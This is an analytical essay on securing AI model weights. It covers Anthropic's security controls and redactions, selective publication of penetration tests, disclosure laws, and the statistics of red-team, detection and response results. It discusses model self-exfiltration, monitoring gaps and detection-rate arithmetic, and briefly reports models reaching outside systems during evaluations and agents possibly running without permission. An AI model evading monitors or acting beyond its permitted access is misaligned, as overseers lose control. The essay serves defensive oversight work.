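The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (August 2026) reported that no rival had published anything comparable to Anthropic's account of failures in its safeguards. Anthropic therefore dominates the public record partly because it publishes more, and the number of its known faults does not show that its security is worse than its competitors'.

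### Anthropic's ten controls

The controls that Anthropic listed in February fall into four groups.

| Purpose | Controls |
|---|---|
| Protect staff accounts and devices | Only pre-approved software runs on staff devices; staff log in with hardware security keys; only approved company devices can log in to systems containing weights; privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour |
| Restrict handling of the weights | A second employee must approve access; technical rules stop anyone writing weights to cloud storage outside the protected area |
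| Restrict the network | Egress limits slow data leaving sensitive environments; barriers separate environments of different sensitivity; sensitive systems refuse privileged operations from unapproved locations |
| Notice an attack | Central logs feed automated detection of unusual activity |

Anthropic explains the purpose of each control but doesn't report its measured effect. For example, egress limits are meant to make removing multi-terabyte weights slower and easier to detect, but Anthropic gives neither the limit nor the time a thief would need. Judging from the list, the design appears sensible, but the list doesn't show how often a second employee approves a request that she should refuse, or how long defenders take to respond to an alarm.

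Anthropic runs one recurring test of the network barriers. When engineers change the infrastructure code, automatic checks confirm, where appropriate, that machines forbidden to communicate still can't. These checks catch mistakes in rules the company has already written, but they don't find the connections nobody thought to forbid, which an attacker would look for.

Anthropic's security systems have also been changing quickly. In April 2026 the company disclosed that it had found errors in its security, training, monitoring and evaluation processes while developing Claude Mythos Preview. It judged that these errors posed no significant safety risk with that model but would be unacceptable with much more capable ones. That month it began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. It reduced the number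 of accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. A test of Anthropic's weight storage published in February would now describe a system that the company has since substantially rebuilt.

### What Anthropic withholds

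Anthropic has cut text from its public risk reports since its first pilot. Anthropic (2025) said it cut some passages from the pilot report because they would have directly increased the risk of misuse, and others because they would have revealed commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. In its February 2026 report, the company removed part of a note on two-person approval and one entire appendix, citing public safety both times.

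The redactions in the August 2026 report matter more for weight theft, because they hide Anthropic's caveats on six of the ten controls. Readers don't know whether the egress limits are among those six, and can't tell a minor exception from a serious gap.

According to the commentary on that report, Anthropic also withheld descriptions of specific weaknesses in its monitoring of agents, to keep them out of search engines and training data. The concern about training data is specific to AI, because future models might learn about gaps in a developer's monitoring from a published description.

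Redaction is less effective against anyone who already has inside access. Anthropic shares the unredacted version of its roadmap with every full-time employee, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company. The Next Web reported that, for the August risk report, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal discussion channels, documents and code, and asked it to check the draft for omissions and excessive redaction. A model with access like that may be able to read what the public can't, so secrecy could leave outside reviewers with less information about the defences against self-exfiltration than the model has.

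Anthropic published the review that Claude wrote. The review called the section it assessed candid and largely faithful. It also ranked one incident among the most informative about the model's alignment and criticised its full redaction, saying that a more abstract account would have been possible. Anthropic called the criticisms fair but left the incident out. The company deserves credit for publishing the objection, because outsiders would otherwise not have known how important the missing incident was.

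In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator thezvi (2026) considered the August report moderately good news, as long as the company was not silently leaving out the worst. He was also unconvinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from exfiltrating themselves, and asked for better arguments. A test result would be better evidence than another argument, but readers would still have to assume that the company had not left out the worst.

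Members of Congress have asked for some of the missing facts. A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office listed questions that Anthropic had not fully answered after its models gained access to outside systems during evaluations. One question was which internal systems a compromised model could reach. Any realistic test of self-exfiltration would start from that access, so outsiders who don't know what it is can't judge whether a test started in the right place.

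The letter also asked for the period, models and types of evaluation covered by the 141,006 runs in which Anthropic had found three incidents. The rate of about one incident in 47,000 runs means little without the number of runs that gave the model any opportunity to reach an outside system.

### How the option of silence weakens good news

Suppose that a developer's security is either strong or weak, and that an outsider considers the two equally likely. A strong system withstands a certain test 90% of the time, and a weak one withstands it 30% of the time. These numbers are invented. If the developer must publish the result whatever it is, and it reports that the testers failed, Bayes' rule gives

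P(strong | testers failed) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75.

The good result raises the outsider's confidence from 50% to 75%. The next table shows how the same result affects that confidence when the developer has more freedom over what to publish.

| What the developer may do | Chance of good news if strong | Chance of good news if weak | Confidence after good news |
|---|---|---|---|
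| Run one test and publish whatever happens | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Run up to three independent tests and publish only a good one | 99.9% | 65.7% | 60% |
| Run one test and hide a bad finding half the time, so that the report looks clean | 95% | 65% | 59% |
| Run one test and hide every bad finding in this way | 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the last row, the outsider has learned nothing, because a clean report was certain from the start. The second row is more worrying in practice because every published word can be true. If the outsider discovered that the good result came on the third attempt, after two bad ones with no repairs in between, their confidence that the system was strong would fall to about 6%. Repairs would change the calculation, since the third test would then have tested a different system.

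A developer's silence is weak evidence of poor security when outsiders don't know whether it ran a test. If half of all developers run one test and publish it only if the result is good, an outsider who hears nothing from a developer should lower the chance that its security is strong from 50% to about 39%. If the outsider knew that the developer had run a test, the chance should fall to 12.5%. Announcing a test in advance therefore makes a bad result much harder to hide.

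For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, though not robustly. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. In return, a company could withdraw unannounced until it had approved the use of its non-public information. It could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

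METR acknowledged the drawbacks of this arrangement. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also held back a few unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It needs good relations with the companies to do its work, and it said this had influenced both the terms of the arrangement and its later judgement calls.

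The redactions matter less because the companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. METR also declared that, except where it had noted otherwise, it knew of no redacted information that was important to its conclusions. This puts the report well above the bottom row of the table, because an assessor who had seen the redacted material vouched that it would not change the conclusions.

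That assurance can't cover a company that withdrew. xAI does not appear among the participants, and under these terms readers can't tell whether METR never asked it, it declined, or it withdrew. If the companies with the most to hide are the most likely to withdraw, a conclusion that is true of the participants may still be too favourable for the industry as a whole.

### Does publication help attackers?

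Developers can argue that publishing a weakness helps thieves, and this is a good argument while the flaw remains unfixed. A description could save an attacker months of searching, and the loss of the weights would be permanent. Sharing the details privately is also risky, because attackers could steal them from any reviewer who holds them. METR, whose most sensitive category of data includes information about model architectures and developers' internal incidents, was under attack in May 2026. After a tip-off, it shut down nearly all its public services and cut off its staff's access to sensitive data until it understood the extent of the campaign.

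The argument for withholding details is much weaker once the flaw is fixed. METR published its account at the end of August, after repairing the faults, and Anthropic has described how its credential exercise succeeded. Both organisations evidently thought that what others could learn outweighed the remaining risk.

The security argument for withholding results is even weaker for summary statistics. A developer could publish the testers' starting access, the working days they spent, whether they removed a decoy file and whether the defenders noticed, all without describing a route. An attacker would learn something from this, because a success would confirm that a route had existed and a narrow scope would hint at what nobody had examined. But Anthropic already says publicly that its ASL-3 protections don't cover state attackers with novel methods, and according to the commentary on its August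 report, it added that no frontier developer currently meets that standard. Someone planning a theft can learn more from that admission than from hearing that five testers failed in a month.

The most useful statistic might be the number of tests the company commissioned, including unpublished ones. Publishing it would prevent the selection described in the second row of the table and reveal almost nothing about the defences.

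### Letting outside reviewers see everything

A developer can also show the full results to a few people who are allowed to report their conclusions but not the details. Anthropic did this with its 2025 pilot, showing METR and an internal review team all the redacted text and asking them to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

Reviewers with this kind of access sometimes publicly disagree with developers. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR used non-public material to examine part of Anthropic's February 2026 report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. That section was about AI speeding up research, so the review does not cover weight security, but it shows that a reviewer can reject a company's reasoning without disclosing its confidential information.

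Outside scrutiny of later reports has depended more on someone requesting it. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the reviewer. As of the August report, the Trust had not requested one. Anthropic has also committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company and to proposing, by 15 December 2026, how governments could support such access. An embedded evaluator could confirm how many tests had taken place, which a reader of published reports can't do.

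### Disclosure duties in law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first American state law aimed at the largest AI developers. It requires them to publish a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer by anyone inside or outside the company. Developers may redact the framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If they do, they must say what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

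None of this requires a company to commission a penetration test or publish the result. Under SB 53, the exfiltration of weights is a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a theft that hurts no one could go unreported. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That might discourage a company from advertising one good test after several bad ones, but no court has settled whether doing so would break the law.

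New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect in January 2027. Amendments brought it close to California's SB 53, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in most cases under the Californian law. Both laws mainly produce descriptions of safeguards and reports of harm.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring evidence from tests. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security classes self-exfiltration as an insider threat and lists security red-teaming as one way to check that defences work. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office and must notify it within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights by people or by the model itself. The public may see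 only a summary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

METR (2025) offers an example framework, based mainly on that chapter, with language that developers can copy. A shared template makes companies' promises easier to compare, but their tests would need a similar template before the results could be compared.

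### Who could check compliance?

RAND has studied how a government or an industry body might verify that developers meet a security standard. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, examined seven American compliance regimes in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that regimes work less well when leadership, requirements, verification or enforcement is underdeveloped. They then sketched three regimes for AI and a fourth option that relies on companies regulating themselves.

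| Approach | Main ways of verifying security | Expected level of security |
|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | Audits, inspections, incident and risk reports, independent government penetration tests | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Incident reports, vulnerability scans, periodic outside audits | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Incident reports, vulnerability scans, periodic outside audits | Medium to low |
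| Self-regulation with government help | No formal verification; companies could get more access to government penetration testing | Low |

The ratings in the last column are the researchers' judgements. Only the strictest regime makes independent government penetration tests part of verification. The two middle regimes depend on scans, which look for known faults, and on audits, which have the same limits as a SOC 2 report. Mitch and colleagues expect the strictest regime to give the most security but also to impose the highest costs on companies. It would also need a new act of Congress.

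Government testers could also imitate attackers that no private team can. A government team might be able to use an intelligence agency's powers and its stock of software flaws that are not publicly known, so if it failed to reach the weights, that would be evidence of security against a much stronger attacker. The fourth option would allow some of this testing without a new regulator, but each company could decide whether to take part and what to disclose.

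In the government and industry regimes, the authority could publicly name a company that failed to comply, but the public would not learn how far the testers got. A regulator that saw every result could publish anonymous totals for the whole industry, such as the number of tests in a year and the number in which a decoy file left the network. With four or five large developers, readers might easily trace these totals to a particular company, so the regulator would probably have to combine several years of results.

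## What can a test result prove?

Even if a developer published the result of every penetration test it commissioned, readers would still have to work out what those results imply about the next attack. A test measures the chance that a particular team reaches its goal from a particular starting point in the time allowed, and a single test gives only a very rough estimate of that chance.

### One success, one failure

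A successful penetration test proves that a path existed for that team on that date. Later failures can't overturn this finding, though a repair can make it out of date. A success shows much less about how often such a team would succeed. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, because a team with a 5% chance would still succeed on its first try one time in twenty.

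For weight theft, though, a developer mostly needs to know whether a path exists, because a thief has to succeed only once.

A failed attempt is weaker evidence, since the team may have missed a path or run out of time. By the same arithmetic, one failure rules out only success rates above 95%.

### Several failures in a row

More failures tighten the limit. Suppose that each test has the same unknown chance p of succeeding and that the tests are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that all n tests fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this result would be a one-in-twenty surprise:

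(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For large n, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for use with more than 30 patients.

| Tests, all failures | 95% upper limit on the chance of success | Rule of three |
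|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 59 | 5% | 5% |
| 299 | 1% | 1% |

Three failed tests are compatible with a team that succeeds more often than not, though they would reassure most boards of directors. A developer would need 59 failures in a row to bring the upper limit on the team's success rate down to 5%. This limit is the highest rate at which the results would not be very surprising, rather than a best guess, and the true rate may be far lower.

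An outsider needs a starting opinion to make a best guess, and with so few tests, that opinion greatly affects the answer. Someone who began by treating every success rate as equally likely would, after three failures, put the chance of success in a fourth test at 20%. Another standard way of expressing ignorance gives 12.5%. But suppose someone began with an expectation of 80%, in line with RAND's scores for criminal syndicates expanding their access at an average company, and gave it the weight of ten earlier tests. After the same three failures, their estimate would fall only to 62%.

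*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns about such conflicts between supposedly neutral starting points, and about the habit of using the 95% limit as a cautious estimate. It advises that "it is better to be candid than conservative," meaning that analysts should state what they already believe and why. For an AI developer, those beliefs would most naturally come from a record of tests and breaches in other sectors.

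Using a cautious estimate for only one of two defences can reverse their ranking. Suppose one defence withstood all ten of its tests and another withstood nine of ten. An analyst who uses the rule of three for the first and the observed rate for the second will estimate failure rates of 30% and 10%, so the defence with the better record looks three times as likely to fail. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes this kind of inconsistency and shows how estimates become increasingly pessimistic when analysts combine several upper limits.

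The second problem arises when testers attack the steps of weight theft separately. Suppose they attempt each of three steps (reaching, reading and moving the weights) ten times and always fail. The 95% upper limit on the chance of success is then 26% for each step, and multiplying the three limits gives about 1.7% for the whole theft. But if the true chance were 26% for every step, all 30 attempts would fail only about once in 8,000 times. Calculating the limit jointly from all 30 failures gives about 0.09%, some twenty times lower. That would be a strong result from a modest programme of testing, but only if the 30 tests were independent.

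### Where real tests break the assumptions

According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, the rule of three requires independent events, only two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Penetration tests rarely meet these conditions.

Developers often hire the same team again, and this alone can mean that the later tests add almost no evidence. Suppose that half of all professional teams know a technique that always defeats a certain system, and the other half never get in. The chance that ten randomly chosen teams would all fail is 1 in 1,024, so that result would be strong evidence against the supposition. But a single team tested ten times has a one-half chance of failing every test, the same as its chance of failing the first.

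Different teams are not fully independent either, since they read the same research, buy the same tools and try the same popular techniques first. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which the many copies of a worm or machines in a botnet typically all fail or all succeed against a given target because they repeat the same attack.

The choice of team can also matter more than the number of tests. Jones (2025), in *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, reports that purpose-built AI agents outperformed most of the professional testers on a live company network, at a fraction of the cost. Repeated failures by typical professionals on that network would therefore have been weak evidence that the agents would fail too. Cheap agents could make 59 tests affordable, but if every test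 used a copy of the same agent, they would all tend to miss the same kinds of vulnerability.

The rules of a test also limit what its result can prove. If a developer puts a cloud provider's machines off limits, failed attacks elsewhere, however many, put no upper bound on the chance that an attack through those machines would succeed. The formula still gives a chance of success, but only for an attacker who obeys the same rules.

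The systems also change between tests. Anthropic substantially rebuilt its defences within a few months of April 2026, so combining tests from before and after that work would mix two different values of p. Changes can also weaken security, because a new service or a forgotten server can open a path that did not exist when an earlier team failed.

Laboratory experiments avoid some of these difficulties. Around 2000, the American defence research agency DARPA ran a programme of such experiments. According to *DARPA Information Assurance Program dynamic defense experiment summary*, the researchers formulated a hypothesis before each experiment and then tested it. The attacking team usually imitated a well-resourced adversary such as a foreign intelligence agency.

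*Lessons learned in using live red teams in IA experiments* (2003) reports over a dozen laboratory experiments with live red teams across two DARPA programmes, in the roughly four years from April 1999. Even if a dozen teams had all attacked one unchanged system and failed, the upper limit on such teams' success rate would still have been 22%.

The number of tests stays small mainly because they are expensive. *Testing a collaborative DDoS defense in a red team/blue team exercise* describes such exercises as very expensive and therefore rare. Its own exercise tested a defence against floods of hostile traffic and ran from October 2002 to May 2003. Even at one test a month, a developer would need almost five years to run 59 tests, and the system being tested would be a different one by then.

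### Counting effort instead of tests

A pass-or-fail result also leaves out how much effort the team made. The formula counts a failed attempt to break in the same whether it lasted two days or six months, though the longer attempt is far better evidence that the defenses hold. A fixed budget makes this worse, because a team that would have broken in during its fifth week counts as a failure if the contract lasts four.

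Gregg Schudel and Bradley Wood proposed directly measuring "adversary work factor", the work an attacker must do to succeed. They hypothesized that it is measurable and reveals the relative strengths and weaknesses of complex information systems, and they developed a method for observing and reporting it. Bellevue University's *Is it time of Security Rating of Software and Systems?* quotes their hypothesis and compares the idea with safe ratings, which specify how long a safe must withstand a burglar.

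A penetration test result differs from a safe's rating in two ways. A manufacturer makes many identical safes, so the rating of one applies to the rest, whereas each developer has its own network and keeps changing it. A burglar who has spent half an hour drilling through one safe also needs another half hour for the next, but a hacker who has spent a month finding a software flaw can use it again in minutes.

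Swedish researchers Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues collected some of the earliest data on attackers' effort. Their pilot experiment, described in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, served more to check whether such data could be collected than to supply data for a model. In a later experiment, described in *Security intrusion process* (1997), undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while the researchers continuously recorded the students' actions.

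In *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) proposed from these experiments that an attack has three phases. The attacker first learns about the system, and any breach at this stage is mostly luck. In the second phase, called the standard phase, the attacker tries known methods, and breaches are much more likely. Once those methods run out, the attacker has to invent new ones, and the chance of a breach falls again.

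During the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, the pattern that engineers use for components that fail at a constant rate. If breaches come at a rate of λ per unit of effort, the chance of getting through an amount of effort T without one is e^(−λT). Setting this equal to 0.05, as before, gives an upper limit on the rate:

λ = 3/T, approximately.

The average effort needed for a breach is 1/λ, so if testers fail to breach the system, their test shows, with 95% confidence, only that the average is at least a third of the effort they spent. Five people who fail after a month have spent five person-months, and have shown that people like them need an average of at least 1.7 person-months for a breach. RAND's OC3 attackers, ten people working for six months, would spend 60 person-months, so they would be almost certain to succeed if the true average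 were 1.7. To show that the average is at least 60 person-months, testers would have to spend 180 person-months without a breach.

Jonsson and Olovsson's phases suggest that this calculation could be wrong in either direction. A short test may end while the team is still learning about the system, when a failure is hardly informative. That is a reason to give testers design documents and source code at the start. A team that has used up the known methods no longer succeeds at a constant rate, so the formula may overstate what a longer attack would achieve. A well-defended store of weights should resist most known methods, and attackers there would presumably spend most of their time inventing new ones. The exponential pattern came from students in the standard phase, attacking a much less guarded system.

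### Estimating time to compromise

Some researchers have tried to calculate an attacker's time from a list of a system's flaws, without running an attack at all. McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, did this for one component of a system at a time, by dividing an attacker's work into three possible processes:

- The component has a known flaw, and the attacker already has a tool that exploits it. The model allows eight hours.
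- The component has a known flaw, but the attacker must find or write the tool. Each try takes 5.8 days, the average delay at the time between the announcement of a flaw and the appearance of a tool.
- The attacker has to wait for a new flaw or discover one. New flaws appear about every 30 days, and a less skilled attacker has to wait for several before finding one that is usable.

In this model, each of the three times is weighted by how likely the attacker is to be in that situation, which depends on the attacker's skill and the number of known flaws. McQueen and colleagues applied it to a small industrial control system before and after security improvements, which cut the number of serious flaws that a scanner could find from 154 to 21, a fall of 86%. But the easiest route to the target went through a component whose flaws fell only from 19 to 11.

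| Attacker's skill | Days to compromise that component, before | After | If it had no known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 55.5 | 79.1 | 193.4 |
| Beginner | 13.2 | 15.2 | 92.0 |
| Intermediate | 6.5 | 7.6 | 45.9 |
| Expert | 2.9 | 3.8 | 21.0 |

McQueen and colleagues report that the repairs increased the time an attacker would need by 13% to 30%, depending on skill, though their own figures for novices imply 43%. Either way, repairing most of the flaws added little time, and less than a day for an expert. The number of flaws a developer has fixed since its last test therefore doesn't show how much harder it has made a theft.

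In the model, an expert takes an average of 21 days to break into a system even when it has no known flaws (last column). If actual times followed an exponential distribution with that average, an expert with only five days would fail 79% of the time. Testers with one week would then be expected not to get in, whether or not the system could withstand a month of attack.

McQueen and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't validated their estimates, so the number of days shouldn't be taken literally. They chose the eight hours "somewhat arbitrarily", partly from Jonsson's experiments with pairs of amateur attackers. One expert sorted 20 sampled flaws by which attackers could exploit them. The model spreads attackers' tools evenly over all known flaws, which McQueen and colleagues call incorrect because attackers are more likely to have tools for flaws that many systems share. It also leaves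 out the possibility that two components have the same flaw, in which case breaking one would make the other easy to break.

*The β-Time-to-Compromise Metric for Practical Cyber Security Risk Estimation* addresses mathematical and methodological shortcomings in the original method, and Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt (2023) update several of its parameters for industrial control systems. Better parameters would help, but a model of this kind can't replace testing a developer's weight storage, because its main input is a list of known flaws and the developer is mostly worried about flaws it doesn't know about.

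### Repeated attempts and the chance of being caught

The limits so far concern the success of a whole test. Within a test or a real attack, the attacker makes many smaller attempts, and the outcome also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and how often the defenders notice one.

Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success, that the attempts are independent, and that nobody is watching. The chance that at least one of 500 attempts succeeds is

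1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

Now suppose that the defenders catch and stop the attacker on 20% of attempts. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes: success (1%), capture (20%) and neither (79%). Only the last lets the attacker try again, so the chance that success comes before capture is

0.01 + 0.79 × 0.01 + 0.79² × 0.01 + … = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20) ≈ 4.8%.

With monitoring, the attack ends after about five attempts on average, so the limit of 500 is almost irrelevant. Without monitoring, making the system harder to break reduces the attacker's chance of success much less. If the developer halved the chance of success per attempt from 1% to 0.5%, an unmonitored attacker would still succeed 92% of the time in 500 attempts. A tenfold reduction, to 0.1%, would leave the chance at 39%.

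This matters for any attacker that can repeat attempts with little effort, as a model may be able to. SC Media's *Why human speed defense has failed*, an opinion piece on the 2026 Hugging Face incident, points out that an agent can use thousands of actions to find out which approaches fail, while a human attacker has to ration time.

Detection is also central to theoretical models of intrusion. *Intrusion process modeling for security quantification* treats an attack as a series of phases that each take time, and defenders may detect the attacker and stop the attack during any of them. *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat* (2024), from the American defence research organisation CNA, found in early runs of its model that an intruder succeeds only if it is several orders of magnitude better at avoiding detection than the defender is at detecting it. Both results come from models, and the many real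 intrusions that went unnoticed for years suggest either that intruders often have such an advantage or that the CNA model overstates defenders' chances.

Lohn extends the calculation to attackers who learn. In his model, an attacker who has broken one layer of defence can pass it freely until the defenders notice and repair everything. With 15 layers that each take about 20 attempts to break, and a 5% chance of detection at each attempt, an attacker has to go unnoticed for almost 300 attempts in a row. Lohn finds that even 100,000 separate attackers would together have less than a 5% chance of a single breach. Doubling the detection rate would reduce that chance to about one in a hundred million.

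The result is just as sensitive to a lower detection rate. If the rate in Lohn's example were 2.5% instead of 5%, his formula would make at least one breach practically certain. Few developers could claim to know their detection rate that accurately. The formula also assumes that each attempt has an independent chance of being detected. If the monitoring can't detect a certain technique at all, an attacker can use it 300 times with no more risk than using it once.

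A penetration test produces much more data on detection than on success. A month's work gives one pass or fail result, but it may include dozens of actions that should have raised an alarm. If defenders noticed 12 of 60 such actions, the estimated detection rate would be 20%, with a 95% range of roughly 11% to 32%. For an attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt, that range corresponds to a 3% to 8% chance of succeeding before being detected. The actions would not be fully independent, so the true range is wider, but a single pass or fail result would narrow the estimate far less.

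### Time to respond

Noticing an attack helps only if someone stops it. Suppose that defenders notice 20% of attempts, as before, but that after noticing one they take long enough to cut off access that the attacker makes another 20 attempts. The attacker's chance of success rises from about 5% to 22%. With another 100 attempts, it rises to 65%. The risk depends on how many attempts the attacker can make during the delay, so a two-hour delay could be harmless against someone who tries something new every day but disastrous against a program that tries something every minute.

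The chance of a successful theft also depends on whether the attacker can try again after being caught. An attacker who could, and who faced the same odds each time, would have a better than even chance of having succeeded by the fifteenth campaign. Defenders can prevent this by fixing the weaknesses the attacker found or by removing the access the attack started from.

Adobe's *A smarter way to measure red team impact* describes how a company can record these times. Its testers independently measure how long the organisation takes to detect them, contain them and remove them completely. Detection time runs from the moment an action should have triggered an alert until the alert reaches the people who respond to incidents, so an alert that sits unread in a log doesn't count. For weight theft, a developer would need to compare the total with the time a thief needs to finish copying the weights,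 since removing the thief afterwards would not bring them back.

Two invented tests show how a bare pass or fail can mislead. In the first, a team tries 40 times to take a decoy file and never succeeds, but the defenders don't notice any of the attempts. In the second, the team gets the file on its fortieth attempt, but only because the organisers told the defenders to watch without intervening. The defenders had flagged eight attempts, starting with the third, and each time were ready to cut off access within minutes.

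The second developer needs to close the path its test found, but a real thief would probably have lost access long before finding it. None of the 40 independent attempts against the first developer succeeded, and none were detected. Those results are compatible with a success rate of up to 7% per attempt and a detection rate of up to 7%. If the success rate were 1% and the detection rate zero, an attacker who made 500 attempts would almost certainly get the weights.

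## How well have such tests predicted breaches in other sectors?

Years of penetration tests at armed forces, government agencies and banks show that testers who get inside a network can usually reach something important, and that the defenders often notice late or not at all. It is much harder to tell whether an organisation that does badly in a test is more likely to suffer a real breach later, because no published study appears to have compared organisations' test results with their later breaches.

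### American military networks

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), has run cyber assessments at the request of Congress since 2003. Red teams imitate hostile states during major exercises, and assessors examine whether the forces can still carry out their missions. The detailed reports are classified, but the office summarises them every year.

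According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office supported more than 70 assessments in the year to September 2025, and red teams were finding it harder to gain and keep access to networks. Nine of the assessments tested physical security and found weaknesses at several sites that allowed access to the networks. The office also often found gaps in how units reported and responded to incidents.

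Earlier results help explain what "harder" means. DOT&E judged in the fiscal 2023 edition of its *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* that most commands had effective defences at the edge of their networks but often lacked defences against anyone who got past them. It had reported in the fiscal 2022 edition that red teams routinely broke through the edge as well.

| Year to September | Assessments | Getting in | Once inside |
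|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 49 | Red teams routinely succeeded | Red teams could not penetrate or move around in at least two commands |
| 2023 | At nine commands and four services | Most commands had effective outer defences | Red teams were "generally successful" |
| 2025 | More than 70 | Harder than before | Harder than before to keep access |

These summaries give no success rates, so nobody outside the Pentagon can turn "generally successful" into a percentage. The improvement may reflect stronger defences, but it may also reflect weaker red teams, which had lost many of their experienced members by 2023 and which DOT&E still thought needed more resources in 2025.

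The two commands in the 2022 row are the best evidence that a determined organisation can do better. Their staff had hardened the headquarters networks so thoroughly that red teams made no progress even when given access. An AI developer would want the same result from an assumed-breach test of its weight storage. But DOT&E described a large gap between its red teams and the most advanced attackers, so the tests of the two commands don't show that a capable state would have failed too.

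### The 2018 review of weapon systems

The most detailed public account of such tests dates from 2018, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, reviewed tests of weapon systems under development. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* found that nearly all the major programmes tested between 2012 and 2017 had flaws that could have compromised their missions. In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a system and a day to take full control of it. Another team copied 100 gigabytes of data.

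One system stopped remote attackers but not insiders or unauthorised people with physical access. It would have passed if its testers had worked only remotely.

Detection was often worse than prevention. One test team worked for several weeks without anyone noticing, and another went undiscovered even though it deliberately made its activity easy to notice. When a team rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal. In another test, the alarm correctly detected the intruders, but the operators had learned to ignore it because it was always red.

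These tests probably understated the danger. Most lasted a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. Testers generally imitated attackers of low to moderate ability. In at least one case, they could not test the contractor's corporate network, although the weapon system relied on it.

A Pentagon test official told GAO that the time needed to break a password or get into a system is not a useful measure, since an attacker with months available doesn't care whether a step takes hours or days. This is a fair objection to measuring security by the attacker's effort when the difference is small compared with the time the attacker has, but a defence that added six months would matter to almost any attacker.

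Many programme officials believed their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never been tested. Officials from one agency could cite a list of security controls but no test results. GAO reported that testers routinely defeated controls that programmes had implemented badly. AI developers who publish lists of controls offer much the same kind of evidence as those officials did.

### Civilian agencies and infrastructure

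The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) tests civilian government agencies and organisations that run infrastructure such as power and water. In one published red-team exercise, it tested a large infrastructure organisation that it considered mature in its security (CISA, 2023). The team gained lasting access, moved between sites, and reached systems next to the most sensitive ones.

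In another exercise, a red team had access to a federal agency's network over eight months in 2023, according to *CISA details security flaws exposed at civilian agency through 'red team' testing* (Livesay, 2024). CISA (2024) blamed insufficient controls, poor collection and analysis of logs, and a detection system that looked mainly for signs of known attacks. It also found that bureaucracy and decentralised teams had hindered the defenders.

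In a third exercise, the team took over the organisation's domain, the central system that manages its accounts and computers, and then its sensitive business systems. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024) concluded that the organisation had relied too heavily on security software on individual machines and had too little protection in the network between them. CISA's most recent exercises covered two infrastructure organisations. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the agency again stressed early detection and the processes and communication it depends on.

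These exercises can't provide a success rate, because CISA chooses which ones to write up and readers would learn less from a test in which nothing happened. The agency's yearly statistics cover more organisations. CISA (2024) analysed 143 risk and vulnerability assessments from the year to September 2023, up from 121 the year before, according to The Record. Valid accounts, such as stolen logins and former employees' accounts, were the most common way in. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they were used in two out of five successful intrusions and that links in targeted phishing emails came second.

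The figure of two in five covers only successful intrusions, so it does not show how often intruders succeeded, which is what a forecaster needs. Still, valid accounts were the most common way in for two years in a row, so whatever these tests measure is fairly stable from one set of organisations to the next. The finding is also relevant to AI agents, which may be given valid credentials for their ordinary work.

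### Testing banks under supervision

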